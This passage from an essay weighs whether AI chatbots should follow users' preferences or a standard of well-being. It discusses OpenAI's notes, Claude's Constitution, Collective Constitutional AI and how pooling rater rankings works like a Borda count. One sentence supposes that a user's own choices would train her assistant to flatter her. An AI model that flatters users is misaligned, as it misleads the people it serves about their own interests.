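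These rules apply a standard of well-being that a lonely user may not have chosen. In other cases OpenAI follows users' preferences. According to the same notes, in January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends thinking at two settings because users preferred faster answers. OpenAI decides which matters to settle by a standard of well-being and which by preference, although it reports having used public input for some of its changes, through a process it calls Collective Alignment.

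Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its chatbot, and the company uses it in training. Its named authors are mostly people but include several Claude models, and the acknowledgements list external reviewers. An article on whose ethics the document contains, in the American law and security publication Lawfare, identifies at least fourteen competing values, including individual well-being and people's right to self-determination. It describes the whole as "WEIRD", social scientists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

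Anthropic has also asked the public. In 2023 it ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 American adults voted on short rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers looked for rules that had support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. Roughly half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own at the time.

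The exercise shows that members of the public can supply principles that engineers can use. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that it included only people in the United States, though the resulting methods may shape products used worldwide. Choosing rules with broad support also tends to favour general ones, for the reason Soper gave about universal needs. For example, people who would disagree about Rosa's cod can all vote for a rule that a chatbot should care about health.

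### Imposed standards and hidden ones

Someone who distrusts machines that serve needs will object that all these documents impose contested standards. Griffin's scholars would object in the same way to a machine that sent them a treadmill. The best reply is to separate what the machine may say from what it may do. An assistant can tell Rosa that she needs less salt to meet a stated limit and show her where the limit comes from, even if she disagrees with the claim, and then help her make the dinner she chooses.

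Someone who distrusts machines that serve desires will answer that such machines also contain a standard, though it is harder to see. Developers choose whom to ask and what to ask, then combine the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that the usual way of pooling different raters' comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it.

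Suppose ten raters rank three replies to a user who wants to lose five kilos by June: a crash diet, a steady plan, and a question about why she wants to lose weight. The raters who have never had an eating disorder rank them in that order. Those who have had one put the steady plan first, the question second and the crash diet last.

| Raters | Crash diet | Steady plan | Question | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
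| 7 without an eating disorder, 3 with | 14 | 13 | 3 | crash diet |
| 6 without an eating disorder, 4 with | 12 | 14 | 4 | steady plan |

Replacing one rater changes the advice. The totals don't show how dangerous the crash diet would be for some people who receive the advice, and readers of the machine's answer can't tell how the raters were divided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a mistake would hurt most, or even to whoever objects most strongly. Either rule would itself be a standard that its designers would have to defend.

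A defender of preferences can reply that developers could publish who their raters were, or let each user's own preferences guide her assistant instead of pooling strangers' choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also recommend that developers consider adapting models to different values. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden raters, but it does little to help Nadia, whose own choices would teach her assistant to flatter her. A developer who corrects for the flattery has to say what her choices ought to have been.

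Some machines can't adapt to each user. A hospital that uses one to plan several hundred dinners may have a single kitchen, which has to cook to the same salt limit for everyone, whether 5 grams or 6. If Rosa is a patient there, she can't eat elsewhere. The hospital could put patients on the committee that sets the limit, print the limit on the menu and explain how to challenge it. It could also offer salt at the table to patients whose doctors haven't forbidden it.
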